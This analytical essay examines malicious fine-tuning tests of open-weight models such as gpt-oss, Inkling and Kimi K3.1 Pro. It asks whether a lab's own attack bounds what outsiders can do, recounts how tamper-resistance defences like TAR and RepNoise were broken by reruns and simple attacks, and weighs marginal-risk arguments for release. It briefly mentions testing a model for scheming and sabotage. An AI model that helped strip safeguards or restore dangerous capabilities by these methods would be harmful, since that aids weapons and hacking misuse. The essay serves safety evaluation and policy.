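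In 2026, outside groups' tests of finished models have been more visible than their fine-tuning of unreleased ones. SecureBio and Irregular, for example, both tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which are closed. A staged release like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, in which vetted partners test the model first, would be a good time for outsiders to attempt malicious fine-tuning, if they had more than a few weeks.

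#### A government tester

A government agency could test every developer's models against the same attacker, which would make results comparable. Its staff could have clearance to see intelligence about real attackers and to handle dangerous biological data. With the right legal powers, it could also require developers to give it access, so they couldn't choose a more lenient tester.

Some governments already have relevant skills. For example, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped run the biology fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*. But that attack was small. An agency would need far more money, and probably the developer's tools, to imitate the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

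The nuclear record shows that a government tester may not stay independent. The NRC gave way to industry pressure in 1998, and in 2026 its commissioners handed the exercises to the plants' operators despite a legal duty to test plants regularly. A government tester may also publish very little, as the NRC does. And a national agency would have little power over a foreign developer, even though anyone in the agency's country could download that developer's weights.

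For now, the most practical option is probably for the developer to fine-tune the model with its own tools, then give independent testers the fine-tuned model, the original weights and their own budget. A government could define the weakest attacker a test may assume and keep some test questions secret, so that the developer can't prepare for them the way the guards prepared for a known number of attackers. The reviewers should also see the danger threshold before anyone sees the scores. OpenAI could have arranged this for gpt-oss even within 14 business days.

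## Is a lab's own best attempt a credible upper bound?

No matter who plays the attacker, the result of a malicious fine-tuning test is the highest score the team reached with the methods it tried. A lab that releases a model because this score is low assumes that no outsider will exceed the score by enough to matter.

### What the claim requires

Suppose the lab tries a set of methods *M*, and the model scores *s*(*m*) after method *m*. The same technique with different data or settings counts as a different method. The lab's result is

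*L* = the highest *s*(*m*) for any *m* in *M*

Let *A* be everything a stated class of attackers could do to the model before a stated date, and let *B* be the highest score anything in *A* would produce.

*L* is always a lower bound on what is possible, because the lab has already achieved it. Noise weakens this slightly, since the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one. Some attackers may not be able to reach *L*. For example, a hobbyist may never match a result that required a lab's private software. *L* is an upper bound for the attackers in question only if *L* ≥ *B*, meaning that they cannot beat the lab's best score.

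The lab already knows how the methods in *M* score, so only a method it didn't try can break the bound. The test provides no direct evidence about those methods. To claim an upper bound anyway, the lab needs four things to be true:

- Better tools: the lab's software, data and staff are at least as good as the attacker's, so that it scores at least as high whenever both try the same technique.
- A wide enough search: for every effective technique open to the attacker, the lab has tried either that technique or one that works as well.
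- Valid tests: a model that scores lower is also less dangerous. Otherwise an attacker could stay below *L* on the test and still build something worse.
- A fixed time horizon: the claim has an end date, because *A* grows as tools improve.

Much better tools can make up for a somewhat narrow search, but they can't rescue an invalid test.

Bounded claims like this are normal in physical security. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can see from the rating that it does not cover a burglar who has an hour.

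### The case for OpenAI's bound

Few outsiders with a seven-figure budget could match OpenAI's tools and expertise. OpenAI probably had better tools because it could use its own training software and private data. Its staff were also well practised, since OpenAI had used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT Agent. The team asked colleagues which training settings would perform best and changed its own where necessary.

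The flat returns from extra methods are better evidence because they reflect the model as well as the lab. In cybersecurity, imitation training and picking the best of several next steps both added little, and in biology, letting several copies vote on the answer didn't help. Wallace and colleagues also had gpt-oss reword the example solutions in its own style, in case another model's phrasing was hurting the results, but saw no improvement. If several approaches all stop at about the same score, the model may be near its limit, which a richer attacker would also hit.

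But these approaches had a lot in common. The imitation examples came from the high-school and uncategorised puzzles the team was already using for reinforcement learning, and the step-picking method relied on the same basic tools. A shortage of good data or a poor scaffold would have held all of them back equally, and the results would have looked just as flat. OpenAI also didn't apply best-of-N scaffolding to every test because it expected little gain, but this was a prediction it hadn't measured.

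### Where OpenAI thinks it may have fallen short

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation" for three reasons, each involving something their assumed attacker could do.

Their training data was small and patchy. A group with practising hackers or virologists could assemble something better, given time.

They used simple scaffolds, either a browser or a command line, and cite earlier work in which hierarchical scaffolds improved performance by tracking the task's overall state and handing parts of it to other agents. The simple scaffolding seems the most serious of the three for cybersecurity, because gpt-oss mostly failed there at keeping a long task on track, which a better scaffold might fix. Specialist hacking software, or a second model to judge several attempts, might also have helped.

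They also did no additional pretraining, and they note that many harmful capabilities come more from combining knowledge about the world than from reasoning. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it knows, so it is not an obvious way to replace the knowledge in the biology documents that OpenAI filtered out.

The methods on this list belong to *A* but not to *M*, as defined above. The search was therefore narrower than the attacker's options, and the people who ran it knew this. The list doesn't show that any of these methods would have beaten OpenAI's score.

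The model card's mixed language about bounds reflects the same uncertainty. OpenAI used the phrase "upper-bound capabilities" for its biology tests, but the phrase describes an aim, not a finding. Its warning that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds begins with "As always", so it may be a standing caveat rather than a particular worry about gpt-oss. Even a standing caveat applies to gpt-oss, though, and the possibility of better elicitation is just as relevant to biology. OpenAI did more to draw out the model's abilities in biology, which makes the bound there more believable, but the difference is one of degree.

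### One good lab against many outsiders

A lab that is clearly better than any given outsider can still be outperformed when there are many outsiders, because only one of them has to do better than the lab. A simple model shows how many outsiders that takes.

Suppose each outside attempt's score is drawn from a normal distribution, and the lab's scores have the same spread but average two standard deviations higher. A typical lab attempt then beats about 98% of outside ones. Suppose also that the lab reports the best of five attempts, which is close to the number of methods OpenAI describes trying in cybersecurity.

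| Who is trying | Expected best score | Chance of beating the lab's best |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, 5 attempts | 3.16 | |
| 10 outsiders | 1.54 | About 3% |
| 100 outsiders | 2.51 | About 20% |
| 1,000 outsiders | 3.24 | About 55% |

The lab's expected best score is 3.16 standard deviations above the outsiders' average, the sum of its head start of 2 and the expected maximum of five draws, 1.16. Outsiders need about 760 attempts for their expected best to match it. If the average outsider scores 30% and the standard deviation is three percentage points, the lab's expected best is about 39.5%, compared with 37.5% for the best of 100 outsiders and 39.7% for the best of 1,000.

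Comparing averages understates the risk that an outsider will beat the lab. With 100 outsiders, the lab's expected score is well ahead of theirs, but at least one of them beats it about one time in five. That is a high failure rate for an upper bound when the lab can't recall the model.

#### What changes the answer

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that everyone's scores vary equally, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, but none of these assumptions is quite right.

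Picking the best of several attempts helps less when the attempts are similar. If any two attempts from the same group have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. If this applies to both groups, the lab's expected best falls to 2.82 and that of 1,000 outsiders falls to 2.29, and the outsiders would need more than 17,000 attempts to catch up. But attempts by one team with one dataset and one scaffold are probably more alike than attempts by unconnected teams. If only the lab's attempts are correlated, about 250 outsiders are enough to match the lab.

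It seems plausible that outsiders also vary more, because they include both people who barely know what they're doing and specialists who know one subject better than anyone at the lab. If their standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, the best of 100 reaches 3.76, well above the lab.

Real scores also have a ceiling, unlike a normal distribution. If the model is already near that ceiling, everyone's results cluster below it and extra attempts achieve little, which is why the flat returns matter so much to OpenAI's case.

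The model also assumes that each outsider starts from scratch. In practice, people publish methods and altered weights that others build on, which raises the average result as well as the number of attempts.

#### How many outsiders are there?

Most of the people behind Casper and colleagues' figure of three million downloads a month aren't trying to make gpt-oss more dangerous, so that figure shouldn't be used as the number of attempts. Cost also limits how many attempts there can be. A thousand attempts at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, and it's hard to believe that a thousand malicious groups each have $1 million to spend on this. If there are ten, the lab's bound would fail only about 3% of the time under the original assumptions. For well-funded attackers, the number of attempts therefore matters much less than whether the lab really is two standard deviations better.

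Cheap attempts can easily number in the thousands. But a hobbyist's average would be much further below the lab's, so the lab's lead in that comparison should be larger than 2. The difficult cases are the university groups, small companies and skilled amateurs in between, who are numerous, fairly capable and often mean no harm.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Research on tamper-resistant models offers a way to check how accurate in-house bounds are. A team builds a defence, attacks its own model, and reports how well the attacks worked. Other researchers then attack the same published weights. The builders benefit when their own attacks do poorly, as does a lab that wants to release a model.

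One such defence is TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as the first method to withstand the rigorous red-teaming its developers tried, which consisted of 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, most of them variations on fine-tuning. The main version was meant to stop a model from recovering knowledge about weapons, as measured by a multiple-choice test called WMDP. The defended model scored about 25% on the biology questions, the score expected from guessing.

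Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. In the developers' tests, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the other had reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

Qi and colleagues found much the same with RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. The original code always processed the training examples in the same order, so the attack always gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples, at two of the learning rates the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

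The developers reported their results accurately. Their published numbers fell within the range that Qi and colleagues obtained, and could be reproduced exactly by turning the randomness off again. A lab can therefore honestly report a repeatable result that is still a poor upper bound, because the result is only one outcome from a wide range.

Other small changes also made attacks more reliable, such as replacing the developers' training program with a widely used one and starting the training more gently. TAR's developers had already found that a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute largely broke the defence, but they didn't emphasise this in their claims.

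Qi and colleagues found that the standard procedure for scoring WMDP questions made an early version of the TAR model appear to have lost knowledge it still had. The model scored about 25% under that procedure. When they asked the questions in the ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, the same weights scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version of TAR fixed this, but often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions.

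#### How far this applies to gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues describe their biology training as "an incremental RL run", in the singular. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling the model's answers, so the intervals don't account for chance variation between training runs. If a second run with a different seed would have scored five points higher, readers could not tell from the paper. Repeating a run on a model with 117 billion weights costs much more than repeating one on a small model, but OpenAI could afford it.

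gpt-oss may also be less sensitive to such changes. The attackers in Qi and colleagues' study were recovering knowledge that a defence had hidden, which can come back suddenly once training gets past the defence. Part of the gain in OpenAI's biology run came from ending refusals, and once the model complies, a luckier run can add little to that part. The rest came from added skill, which probably builds up more gradually. Qi and colleagues' study is good evidence that one run isn't enough, but it doesn't show how far OpenAI's scores would move.

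#### Later retests

The pattern has continued since 2024. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence against simple, well-known attacks that nobody had systematically tried on them. These attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it more easily by other means.

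The latest challenge is to a more promising defence, making pretraining itself safer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that two models can give the same answers but respond differently to further training, because their weights represent the same behaviour differently. By changing only that representation, its experiments reproduced the apparent resistance of a safer-pretrained model in an ordinary one with little effort. Slow progress in a fine-tuning attack may therefore mean that the weights are hard to train rather than that the model has little to recover. In that case, an attacker who found a better way to train them would get further than the tester did.

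Casper and colleagues summarise the record up to March 2026. Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other people attack the models, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. The gap is a bit smaller than it sounds, because 300 steps with 64 examples each would use 19,200 examples. But they also note that longer-lasting defences tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

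### Using a strong attack to bound weaker ones

More encouraging evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which testers tried to predict attacks they hadn't seen. The paper proposes testing a model with attacks more powerful than the ones it is likely to face, an idea borrowed from engineering, where designers make a building strong enough to carry several times its intended load.

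Researchers made 64 versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using eight methods for removing biology knowledge, and added a published TAR model. They then tested all 65 against five attacks that used only carefully chosen prompts and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks.

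They also used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the co-authors there, who were a minority of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The upper bound therefore failed on about 2% of models for published attacks and about 8% for the private one. This is a good result for a test that needs fairly few resources, and the higher failure rate for an unfamiliar attack is expected.

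The study by Che and colleagues supports a narrower claim than OpenAI needs, because it used a strong kind of attack to bound a weaker kind. OpenAI used its own fine-tuning to bound other people's, so its safety margin has to come from being better at fine-tuning than they are. The study is more relevant to a developer of closed models who wants to know what attackers might achieve with prompts.

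A comparison with Qi and colleagues also shows how much a short attack can underestimate the upper bound. Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning to 16 steps and 128 examples. That was enough to undo most of the methods, and for six of the eight, a single step raised the WMDP biology score by more than 25 percentage points. But their attacks raised the best TAR model's score only from 28% to 36%, while Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step attacks on TAR passed 60%. The two teams may not have used identical weights, but an upper bound of 36% for TAR would have been more than 24 points too low.

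Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the models, which suggests that many attacks exploit the same weaknesses. If that holds for capability training too, a crowd of outsiders would discover less than the calculation implies when it treats their attempts as independent. However, the two harmful fine-tuning attacks were unlike the rest and differed considerably from each other.

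### How much can better elicitation add?

The size of the error matters as much as whether there is one. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an open model's hacking with very little money and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a coding model, with a scaffold that other researchers had built for hacking competitions.

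They considered five kinds of improvement: making more attempts, letting each attempt run longer, having the model revise its own instructions after a failure, training it on its own successful solutions, and having it redesign the scaffold's workflow. With a budget of eight hours on one H100, the score on InterCode CTF, a set of high-school hacking challenges, rose by more than 40% relative to the starting score. At the November price, that computing would cost about $24.

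This is a large gain for so little money, but it doesn't transfer directly to gpt-oss. The final test had 36 fairly easy challenges, and the starting model had much less training in tool use than gpt-oss, which left more room for improvement.

The list of options is more useful for judging OpenAI's bound. Wei and colleagues compared several earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, and found that none varied more than two of the five options. OpenAI did more for gpt-oss, training the model and trying extra scaffolding. But Wallace and colleagues don't list automatic redesign of the scaffold among the methods they tried, and they name the scaffold as one of their weak points.

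Wei and colleagues also found diminishing returns from more attempts and from longer ones. A lab can therefore get most of the benefit of a method without exhausting it, but pushing further on a familiar method is a poor substitute for trying a neglected one. OpenAI's own results fit this, since in biology the browser and removing refusals did more than the specialist training.

Nobody has measured these gains systematically for large open models. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and extra reasoning raised a model's performance well above the advertised level, and they describe such hidden capabilities as poorly understood. They add that nobody yet knows which variations of an attack a tester must include and which are redundant, so a lab can't use a checklist to establish that its search was wide enough.

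### What has happened to gpt-oss since its release

The most direct way to refute OpenAI's bound would be to fine-tune gpt-oss and beat OpenAI's scores on the same tests. Sixteen months after the release, nobody appears to have published such a result.

The lack of public reports of a more dangerous version is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions private and hasn't published the tacit knowledge questions, so an outsider couldn't make a full comparison. Someone who had built a more dangerous biology model for bad reasons would keep quiet about it, and a responsible researcher might too. The lack of reports is slightly stronger evidence in cybersecurity, where OpenAI drew its challenges from public competitions and many legitimate researchers want a better hacking model, though most of them have moved on to newer models.

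We also can't estimate how often a developer's best score holds up as an upper bound, because there is only one known case and no one has tried to replicate it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The closest available evidence is the track record of tamper-resistant defences, which is poor.

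The bound also becomes less reliable over time, and OpenAI never said how long its claim would hold. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once attackers have a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of raising their costs. The same applies to adding capability, because AI agents can now supply much of the training skill that few outsiders had in August 2025.

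OpenAI's biology scores were a credible upper bound at the time of the release for an attacker who can remove refusals, connect a browser and do little more, because the team did all of that and also a lot of training. For the well-funded attacker OpenAI described, the scores are a serious estimate with an unknown error. OpenAI's team was probably better at reinforcement learning than such an attacker, but it did not try pretraining and had less time to collect data. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds, and the weaknesses its team reported in the data and scaffolds are good reason to believe this.

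## Does the attacker matter less when similar models are already public?

OpenAI also had an argument for releasing gpt-oss that doesn't require an upper bound. If attackers could do about as well with an open-weight model they already have, publishing gpt-oss adds little danger, even if OpenAI has misjudged how capable those attackers are.

Suppose a lab fine-tunes its new model and the best existing open model in the same way, and they score 42% and 40% on a test of dangerous skills. A better-funded attacker might get ten more points out of each. The lab's estimate of the new model's absolute danger is then ten points too low, but its estimate of the difference is still right. For an attacker *a*, the lab needs to know only

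*N*(*a*) − *E*(*a*)

where *N*(*a*) is the highest score the attacker could reach with the new model and *E*(*a*) is the highest they could reach with any existing one. A mistake about the attacker's money or skill cancels out if it shifts both terms equally.

The mistake doesn't cancel out if the attacker gains more from one model than from the other. The new model and a public one could be equally capable at release, but the new one might improve much more with training. A hobbyist who only removes refusals would gain nothing by switching to the new model, while a funded team might gain a lot.

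The cost of running the models matters too. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and fits on one large processor, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion and Kimi K2 has about a trillion. For someone who can't run the bigger models, gpt-oss may be a large improvement on what they had before. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and that how easy a model is to fine-tune and run could also make a difference.

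### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it couldn't meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights. This seems backwards. A mistake about a model's absolute danger does more harm when the developer can't withdraw the model, so absolute risk should count for more.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

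| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Better than the rivals by a statistically significant margin |

They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance what open models could do.

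The TroubleshootingBench result is the hardest to reconcile with this, because gpt-oss beat the rivals on that test even before malicious fine-tuning. gpt-oss therefore added most in troubleshooting, which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for novices, although it still scored below the expert threshold.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own closed model o3, not with any other open-weight model. Its claim about marginal risk in this area therefore depends on gpt-oss's low absolute scores, which OpenAI calls probable lower bounds.

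### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested the rival models as released, without the same tools. Wallace and colleagues accept that this underestimates the rivals. Correcting for it would shrink gpt-oss's apparent lead and so strengthen the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little. The researchers expected most other differences in setup to favour gpt-oss too, so a rival that still beat it was probably better.

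They tried to fill part of the gap by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that seemed to be DeepSeek R1 with browsing added. The test gives some idea of what R1 could do with a browser, but not of what it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's claim that some open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests comes from a different comparison, which used the released gpt-oss without browsing. That matches the rivals' conditions more closely, but it understates what gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI had trained it to browse and an attacker would use browsing. The comparison understates gpt-oss even more on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so any rival would at least match it. For other models that refused, OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and repeated sampling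 to get answers.

| Feature of the comparison | gpt-oss's apparent lead is | Correcting it would make the marginal risk look |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss | Too large | Smaller |
| The fine-tuned gpt-oss had a browser and the rivals didn't | Too large | Smaller |
| OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss without its browser | Too small | Larger |
| The released gpt-oss refused the long-form questions | Too small | Larger |
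| OpenAI may not have got the most out of gpt-oss | Too small | Larger |

The conclusion about biology probably holds, because even with extra training and a browser, gpt-oss was clearly ahead on only one of the four tests. Nobody knows, though, how much the rival models would have improved with the same training and browser. Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, which is fair, but fine-tuning just one would have shown roughly how large the error was.

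If the rival models were more dangerous than OpenAI measured, the decision to release gpt-oss looks safer, but attackers already had better tools than anyone had reported.

### What Thinking Machines did for Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used the marginal-risk argument in July 2026. It published the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-weight model, on 15 July and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

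It tested the models in three ways. Its internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking, as well as general misuse and harmful content in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
- FAR.AI tested weapons-related and hacking capabilities.
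- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

Of the four outside testers, only FAR.AI did work that bears directly on what a malicious user could build or break into. The other three covered real risks, but the phrase "four outside testers" suggests that Inkling's dangerous capabilities received more scrutiny than they did.

Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. It calls this a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) both call these versions "refusal-suppressed variants". The company found that they gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models.

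As the company describes it, this training removed refusals but did not add skills. The altered models resemble OpenAI's helpful-only version of gpt-oss more than the biology version, which OpenAI also trained on browsing and specialist data. The result is reasonable evidence about what a hobbyist could do, but "worst-case" is too strong a term.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's computing budget | Seven figures in US dollars | None given |
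| Attacker's skill | Technical expertise and knowledge of machine learning | None given |
| Described training | Removing refusals, and training for biology or hacking | Removing refusals |
| Dangerous-capability scores of the altered models | Published | Unpublished |
| Open models used for that comparison | Named | Unnamed |

Thinking Machines also doesn't define "material" risk, or say how many attempts the altered models got or how long it expects its conclusion to hold. The safety scores in its model cards come from tests of how the released models respond to harmful and harmless requests, yet the company writes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model.

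Its conclusion is still believable for hacking, because much better open models were available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking capabilities similar to those of a leading closed model from February. Inkling would have had to improve far more with training than GLM-5.2 to give a hacker much new capability.

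Thinking Machines gives no comparable figures for biology. It did consider whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio might make harmful knowledge easier to use. This matters because OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's restriction to text as a limit on its use in laboratories. The ability to handle images was not new in itself, since Kimi K2.6 was already open and scored higher than Inkling on vision tests.

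### Small steps

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that open models can become dangerous without any single release adding much risk. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually bring open models to High or Critical capability.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 50% on some test, the best open model scores 30%, and every developer considers a three-point increase immaterial. Seven releases that each add three points would bring the best open model to 51%, even though each developer told the truth about its own release. Measurement error makes this worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a developer could honestly describe a real three-point increase as no measurable change.

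If one developer publishes a dangerous model without testing it, that model also becomes part of the baseline, and every other developer can then publish an equally dangerous model and correctly report a marginal risk of zero. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, so nothing obliges developers to use a stricter test.

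One remedy is to measure each release against a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2026, instead of the latest open models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for something closer to an absolute test, in which evaluators would decide whether an open model at a given capability level can be released safely under current conditions.

### How capable open models are in late 2026

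Recent steps have been large. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computing power in later training.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability to rank Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most capable open-weight model on 3 December. It scored 337, which the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

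The best evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 failed to take control of the program in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Chrome, while the best comparison models succeeded at an average of 20 (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

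By December, open models had become more capable at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than before. AISI treats Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, as representative of the best closed models of that month. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, and it thinks this has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

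The danger can grow rapidly even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same, because closed models are improving too. OpenAI had already rated one of its closed models High in cybersecurity before July, so an open model that matches the best closed model of June has probably reached that level too, although OpenAI hasn't published a rating for it. If so, the outcome that Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to avoid has already happened in hacking. These measurements don't cover biology, so they help little in judging how close open models are to the equivalent level there.

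#### What the developers tested

Moonshot does not appear to have published a malicious fine-tuning test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it did publish a related experiment. The company found that the model's hacking skill had grown with general training, so it removed security-related data from two stages of training before the open release. It then compared the result with a version trained on all the data. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the models had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the figures for the older Kimi K3 and a rival DeepSeek model.

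| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The 90.5% figure is more useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve. Someone with good security data could train the released model on it and might recover much of the difference. An attacker with better data than Moonshot's, or a better scaffold, might do even better. Moonshot has in effect published one result of the kind a malicious fine-tuning test would try to measure, without specifying an attacker.

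Moonshot justifies the release partly by noting that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This baseline is too generous. A closed model's developer can block requests and ban accounts, so a criminal can do less with it than its test scores suggest. The DeepSeek comparison is better, because attackers can download that model too.

It is unclear whether Amazon ran a malicious fine-tuning test on Ergo. Amazon's launch announcement (2026) focuses on coding and business tasks. It is also unclear whether Z.AI ran such a test on GLM-5.3, although its framework recommends them.

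### If others will release anyway

Developers can answer the small-steps objection by arguing that withholding one model achieves little if someone else soon publishes an equivalent. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone who wanted to write exploits could have used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher in Moonshot's own test.

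This reply is convincing for a developer that is well behind, as Thinking Machines was with Inkling, but weaker for the leader. AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on its cyber ranges, which require long intrusions through a network. Moonshot's release may therefore have added little for an attacker who needs a single exploit, but a good deal for one who wants a model to carry out a whole attack. Marginal risk depends on the attacker's goal as well as their budget.

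Holding a model back gives defenders time to prepare, even when someone else will eventually catch up. Thinking Machines notes that a model withheld today can become less risky as defences improve, and it recommends giving defenders early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses. A three-month delay helps a lot if software companies use it to repair flaws, but it probably helps less in biology, where better vaccines and detection systems take years to develop.

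Every developer can also give the same reply. If ten companies would each hold back a dangerous model as long as the others did, but each expects the others to publish, all ten will publish, and no company can solve this alone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a government could ban open models that fail a safety assessment, because most users get them through hosting sites and cloud companies that the law can reach. It recommends international cooperation, particularly with China, to deal with what the law can't reach. A ban would do little about copies that attackers already have, so it would need to come before the model's release. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

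A comparison of dangers also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* points out that open models can speed up safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Its author worries most about far more powerful future systems escaping human control, and thinks these benefits could outweigh some of the harm from misuse. A developer can reasonably make that argument for releasing a dangerous model, but it should then say that it is accepting the danger for the sake of the benefits, not that the release adds no danger.

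## What should a written attacker specification contain?

OpenAI's two arguments for releasing gpt-oss, the upper bound and the small marginal risk, both depend on who the attacker is. A lab that relies on either argument should describe its attacker in writing before testing. Regulators, standards bodies and labs have published texts that ask for parts of this description, but few of these texts contain numbers.

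### What existing texts ask for

#### The EU's Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act's binding rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers that sign the Code must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario and use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds.

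This is a good rule, but the developer writes the scenarios and so chooses the misuse actors. The Code requires only that the scenarios be appropriate in number and detail.

The Code describes only one attacker in numbers, and that attacker is trying to steal a model's weights. It is roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target. Developers must guard against this theft only until they publish the weights, so the description stops applying when anyone can fine-tune the model.

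Signatories must also add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

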